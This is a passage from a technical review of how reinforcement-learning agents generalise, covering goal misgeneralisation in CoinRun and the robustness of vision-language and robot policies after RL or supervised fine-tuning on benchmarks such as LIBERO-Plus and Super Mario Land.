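This holds for both the training levels and the held-out levels, so the two policies also have the same generalisation gap. Adding more levels of the same kind doesn't help. Langosco and colleagues trained on 100,000 levels, far more than agents needed to close the gap in the original CoinRun, so their agents would have scored very well under the standard protocol. Only an out-of-distribution test, with coins in places where the training generator never put them, can distinguish the two policies.

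Such a test still has to distinguish a capable agent with the wrong goal from one that has merely become confused. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing two explanations of the path $\tau$ that the agent takes. One assumes that the agent is pursuing some reward $R$, and the other that it is following some fixed set of reactions $d$ without a goal:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

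The weights $\eta$ are the prior plausibility of each reward or set of reactions. If the test reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger on average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation.

They tried this on artificial paths in a 20 × 20 grid. Paths that led directly to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while paths that mostly wandered had a probability of 0.07. For a game like CoinRun, the sums are too large to compute, so diagnosing the agent's behaviour depends on watching it and on tests like the permeable wall. The HackAtari scores don't show whether an agent is goal-directed either, because a score of 0 in *Bank Heist* could come from skilfully pursuing the wrong goal or from doing nothing sensible.

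### Poor learning or an ambiguous task

One can object that the test unfairly penalises agents for not learning the goal the designers intended. Going right earned the full reward on every training level, and nothing in training indicated that the coin was the goal. The same applies to *Pong*, where the opponent tracked the ball in every training game.

Langosco and colleagues largely accept this. They write that the training levels leave the reward underspecified, so the agent will fail unless its learning algorithm happens to favour the intended goal. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training gave no reason to prefer shape to colour, so neither choice is a mistake.

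Their results with mixed training levels also support the objection. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents were much better at going for the coin, and more such levels helped further. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level went for coins anywhere in a level. CoinRun agents can evidently learn the intended rule once the training levels contradict the shortcut.

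Ambiguity is only part of the explanation, because agents were also slow to give up a shortcut that sometimes failed during training. In a maze game with cheese as the goal, agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner later went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training. Once the region was larger than one square, going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese, but the agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

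Ghosh and colleagues' argument about acting under uncertainty suggests another reply. If training is consistent with two goals, a sensible agent should try to satisfy both when doing so takes little extra effort. A CoinRun agent could touch a coin near its path and then continue to the right. Running past the coin makes sense only if the agent has settled on one goal, and standard training gives it no incentive to keep considering the other.

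If the task is to blame, its designer also has to predict which details of training will matter. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, which used up one key each. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key was worth collecting. In the test, keys outnumbered chests two to one, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. The reward was correct throughout, and a designer would have had to foresee that the ratio of keys to chests mattered. Moving 2% of the coins is similarly easy, but only for someone who already suspects that the agent is ignoring them.

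## Pretrained vision-language models trained by reinforcement learning

Almost all the agents in the earlier experiments learned to see from scratch, using only the rewards of one game. Developers first train a vision-language model on large collections of images and text, after which it can answer questions about pictures it has never seen. Researchers turn such a model into an agent by having it write its action as text, such as "turn left", or by training it to output motor commands for a robot, in which case they call it a vision-language-action model.

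Pretraining on images and text ought to reduce observational overfitting. Photographs show mugs of many colours, on different tables and in different light, but the accompanying text mentions a mug each time. A network that learns to match images with text therefore needs features that respond to a mug whatever its colour or surroundings. Training from scratch in one unchanging scene does not require such features, and agents trained this way did badly when the colours or background changed.

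However, the text also mentions tables, walls and lighting, so the features presumably describe the background as well as the mug. The model learns to map features to actions in later training, called fine-tuning, which usually covers only a few scenes. If the mug is always at the left end of the table in those scenes, reaching left works as well as looking for the mug, and pretraining doesn't prevent the model from learning to do that instead.

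The studies below mostly compare supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to copy example answers or demonstrations, with reinforcement learning, which lets it try actions and rewards the successful ones. None of the studies tests an agent trained from scratch on the same held-out scenes, so they can't show how much pretraining contributes.

### Red cards and unfamiliar cities

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-Vision model on two tasks with images. In one, a card game, the model sees four playing cards and must combine their values into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. The model trained on spades and clubs and was tested on hearts and diamonds. Suit doesn't affect a card's value, so the task stays the same.

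In the navigation task, the model sees street photographs taken in four directions and follows written instructions, such as turning at a named restaurant. It trained on 1,000 routes in New York and was tested on 18 routes in nine cities. Two of the test routes were new routes in New York, and the rest were in other cities, so most of the streets and landmarks were in places it had not trained on.

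Both methods started from a model that had already received some supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement-learning agents used PPO. The table shows test success rates.

| Test | Starting model | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Routes in nine cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The percentages in the second row are out of 18 routes, so they correspond to 3, 2 and 14 successes. The rise to 14 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the decline under supervised fine-tuning is only one route.

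In the card game, supervised fine-tuning also worked poorly on the kind of cards the model trained on. Chu and colleagues tried several learning rates and froze different parts of the network, but no version scored much above 30% on those cards. The low score on red cards is therefore partly due to a failure to learn the game, and the generalisation gap is smaller than it would seem from that score alone.

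Reinforcement learning made the model better at reading the cards, while supervised fine-tuning made it worse. Chu and colleagues suspect that supervised fine-tuning mainly trains the model to reproduce the reasoning in the example answers rather than the card values, which take up less of the text. Fine-tuning can evidently degrade pretrained features or the model's use of them.

The reward may explain part of the improvement. Agents earned 5 points for a correct formula but lost 1.5 for misreading the cards, and the navigation task had a similar penalty for missing a landmark. They received direct feedback on what they saw as well as on whether they succeeded. Removing these penalties would show whether rewarding success alone is enough.

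The agents also had up to five attempts at each set of cards, saw an error message after each failure, and needed only one success. Reinforcement learning gave them practice in using those messages, whereas the supervised examples contained only correct first attempts. Chu and colleagues added failed attempts and error messages to the supervised examples in a text-only version of the game, but the model still did badly when the rules changed. They did not report the same check for red cards.

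*RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (October 2026) qualifies the finding about vision. It trained agents on four tasks with images. Success in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, rose from 13% to 80%, and in all four tasks the agents' answers to questions about the images improved more than with supervised fine-tuning. The paper attributes these gains to changes in where the model looks rather than to better perception. The two papers are compatible if reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to use features it already has. However, the Sokoban scores measure how well the agents learned the task, not how well they cope with new visuals.

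### New tables, objects and starting positions

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, tested changes in appearance separately from other changes. They fine-tuned OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model built on a 7-billion-parameter language model and already trained on a large collection of robot demonstrations. A simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on a plate. Training included 16 objects, 16 table surfaces and varied positions for the object and plate.

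The imitation agent trained on 16,000 demonstrations by a motion planner, a program that calculates a path for the arm. Adding more demonstrations did not help. The reinforcement-learning agent trained on 140 demonstrations and then with PPO, with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it on the plate. The table shows average success over three runs. As with KAGE-Bench, the relative loss is the drop in success as a share of training success.

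| Test | Imitation | PPO | Relative loss, imitation | Relative loss, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | – | – |
| New tables | 71.9% | 84.4% | 8% | 10% |
| Strong texture over objects and arm | 55.7% | 63.0% | 29% | 33% |
| Strong texture over the whole image | 50.5% | 66.7% | 35% | 29% |
| New objects | 45.3% | 71.4% | 42% | 24% |
| New receptacles instead of the plate | 61.5% | 75.0% | 21% | 20% |
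| New positions of object and plate | 56.8% | 80.7% | 27% | 14% |
| New starting pose of the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% | 57% | 15% |
| Object moved during the episode | 28.6% | 74.5% | 63% | 21% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that PPO is no more robust to new appearances than imitation. This refers to the relative loss, since PPO had the higher success rate in every test. With new tables, the generalisation gap was 9 points for PPO and 6 for imitation. Liu and colleagues suggest that neither method adds visual robustness beyond what the agents gain from practising on varied tables.

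With the strong texture over the objects and arm, the PPO agent completed the task more often than the imitation agent, despite grasping the right object less often (80% of episodes, against 84%). Its advantage therefore came after the grasp, and was not necessarily due to better perception of the altered images.

New objects affected the imitation agent much more than the PPO agent. In one example, the imitation agent kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding. Liu and colleagues think that PPO's trial and error teaches the agent to grasp in a way that depends less on the type of object. But unfamiliar receptacles reduced both agents' success by about a fifth, so PPO's advantage depends on what is new in the scene.

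The largest differences appear when the arm starts in a new pose or the object moves during the episode. The planner's demonstrations include no such events, so the imitation agent had little chance to learn to recover. PPO agents make their own mistakes in training and visit a wider range of positions. Recovering from errors matters here, as it did in the clothing game of Ghosh and colleagues.

This comparison is therefore partly between two sets of experience. Human demonstrations, or planned ones that include corrections, might narrow the difference. Other recent papers also suggest that the training data matter. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) aims to close the gap for vision-language models by filtering the supervised examples. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves in a simplified model that supervised fine-tuning generalises to new reasoning problems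 if the training data cover the required solution methods well, but it does not address new scenes.

### LIBERO-Plus: small changes to familiar scenes

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten robot policies on altered versions of LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Nine learned to act from demonstrations, and only the tenth, RIPT-VLA, had further training by reinforcement learning. RIPT-VLA builds on OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with a different fine-tuning method, so comparing RIPT-VLA with OpenVLA-OFT gives an idea of what reinforcement learning added. The table gives success rates in per cent for five of the policies and five of the seven kinds of change.

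| Policy | Fine-tuning | Original | Background | Lighting | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Imitation | 76.5 | 25.3 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | Imitation | 95.3 | 92.5 | 68.2 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 72.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Imitation | 97.1 | 92.4 | 85.8 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 |
| π0 | Imitation | 94.2 | 78.5 | 79.6 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 |
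| RIPT-VLA | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 97.5 | 90.4 | 87.9 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 76.5 |

The first two policies have the same pretraining and see the scene from one fixed camera, but with new backgrounds one succeeds in 25% of episodes and the other in 92%. Pretraining alone therefore doesn't determine whether a policy tolerates new backgrounds. OpenVLA-OFT predicts several actions at once, as continuous values instead of text tokens, but the comparison doesn't show which difference in fine-tuning accounts for the gap.

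Even policies that handle new backgrounds well still have difficulty when the external camera's viewpoint changes. A wrist camera helps because it moves with the arm and keeps its close view of the object. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under camera changes drops from 60% to 17%.

Fei and colleagues also found that policies had learned shortcuts. Several did almost as well when extra objects cluttered the scene, but much worse when the target object moved, which suggests that they had learned to reach for a fixed position. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the researchers changed the instruction to name a different grocery item in the same scene, the policies usually fetched the original item. The underlying language model had learned what the words mean during pretraining, but fine-tuning evidently did little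 to make the policies depend on the instruction.

### Why reinforcement learning helped in one study and not the other

Liu and colleagues found that PPO more than doubled success with new starting poses. On the corresponding test in LIBERO-Plus, RIPT-VLA scored 36.7% and OpenVLA-OFT scored 37.2%. Across all seven kinds of change, the two models' scores differ by less than 3 points.

The agents had different amounts left to learn, which could explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues' agent had seen only 140 demonstrations before PPO, so it had to learn most of the skill through practice, with varied tables, objects and positions. OpenVLA-OFT already succeeds in 97% of the original LIBERO episodes. RIPT-VLA makes several attempts from the same situation and discards them if all succeed or all fail. With a starting policy this good, it probably discards most attempts. Practising in the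 original scenes also gives the policy no reward for handling altered ones.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (September 2026) reports a similar result for π0.5, a successor to π0. After imitation learning, PPO training in the original LIBERO scenes changed the standard policy's scores on two kinds of generalisation test, Swap and Task, by at most 4 points. Reinforcement learning can add new movements to the training data, but the rewarded scenes and instructions stay the same.

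More varied demonstrations helped. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful episodes with altered scenes, which raised its total score on the benchmark from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but the new camera angles in training differed from the test angles by only 5 degrees, so this gain is weak evidence that the model can handle very different views. Success with new starting poses, which the extra data did not include, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

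*ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports the newest LIBERO-Plus result here, an overall success rate of 87.8%, which is 2.1 points above π0.5. The success rate is 96.2% with new starting poses and 94.1% with new backgrounds, but according to the paper, the method doesn't solve changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of objects. The model learned from demonstrations, so robustness to starting poses doesn't require reinforcement learning.

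### From Super Mario Land to another game

In *Odysseus*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning and tested it on a game it had not been trained on. The model receives the current frame of *Super Mario Land*, describes the scene in words, reasons about what to do and names the buttons to press. Its reward is the distance Mario moves forward.

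The model was first fine-tuned with supervised learning on about 5,000 frames from ten levels, with answers written by a stronger model. It was then trained with PPO on five of those levels. Its average progress from the start of these levels rose from 270 to 1,512, out of a possible 2,316. The table compares the gains over the original model in four tests from May 2026.

| Test | Increase in progress |
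|---|---|
| Training levels, from the start | 459% |
| Training levels, from 50 hand-picked situations | 32.2% |
| Five other levels, from 50 hand-picked situations | 41.5% |
| All 32 levels of *Super Mario Bros.*, from the start | 23.1% |

The gain shrinks from 459% to 32% even though the levels are the same, so unfamiliar layouts can't be the reason. The agent may have learned what to do only along its usual route. The hand-picked situations may also be harder, or so far into a level that less distance is left to gain.

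The five other levels were new to PPO, but frames from them appeared in the supervised stage. *Super Mario Bros.* is a cleaner test because the supervised frames came only from *Super Mario Land*. Its levels and graphics are different, but Mario still needs to run right and jump. Some of the 23% gain could therefore come from pressing those buttons more often, whatever is on the screen. Testing a policy that ignores the image and always runs right while jumping, like the one in KAGE-Bench, would show how much of the gain depends on using the image.

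Shi and colleagues also compared their model with a PPO agent that trained a small convolutional network from scratch. In one difficult section of the first level, the pretrained model needed about half as much practice to reach a similar result, even though they had given the PPO agent a simpler choice of buttons. This shows that pretraining speeds up learning, but they did not report the PPO agent's results on new levels.

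Tests in other games also suggest that skills transfer only partly. *GROW* (2026) trained an agent by reinforcement learning on some *Minecraft* tasks and tested it on others. Success in combat rose from 45.0% to 85.0% on the practised tasks and from 19.8% to 47.5% on the others. All the tasks come from the same game, so much of the artwork was familiar. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on one game at a time and found limited benefits in other games. Practising FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, even made a model worse at the number puzzle 2048. On tasks that need only one answer, training on a broad set improved performance on held-out tasks, while training on a narrow set could reduce it.

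### When held-out scenes may be in the pretraining data

In Procgen, researchers who keep a level out of training know that the agent has never seen it. With a pretrained model, they can usually say only that the scene was absent from fine-tuning. Llama-3.2-Vision had almost certainly seen pictures of hearts and diamonds before Chu and colleagues trained it on black cards. It may also have seen landmarks in the test cities, and images of *Super Mario Bros.* are common online.

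Comparisons between two fine-tuning methods can still be fair, because both start with the same knowledge. But a high score on red cards doesn't show that the model could handle a kind of image it had never seen. Knowing what a game looks like is not enough to play it well. GPT-5.4 is a much more capable general model than Qwen3-VL-8B, but it averaged only 310 on the five training levels of *Super Mario Land*, compared with 270 for the untrained Qwen model.

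Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) includes tests that account for the possibility that pretraining already covered the test environment. The agent learned from recordings of people playing some games and was tested on others. One of the held-out games is *Minecraft*, but the underlying Gemini model was trained on a large amount of online material about it. Another is *ASKA*, a Viking survival game that the researchers chose partly because it only became available in June 2024. They also tested the agent in new scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that creates interactive worlds. These scenes can't have been in the training data, though the kinds of objects in them probably were.
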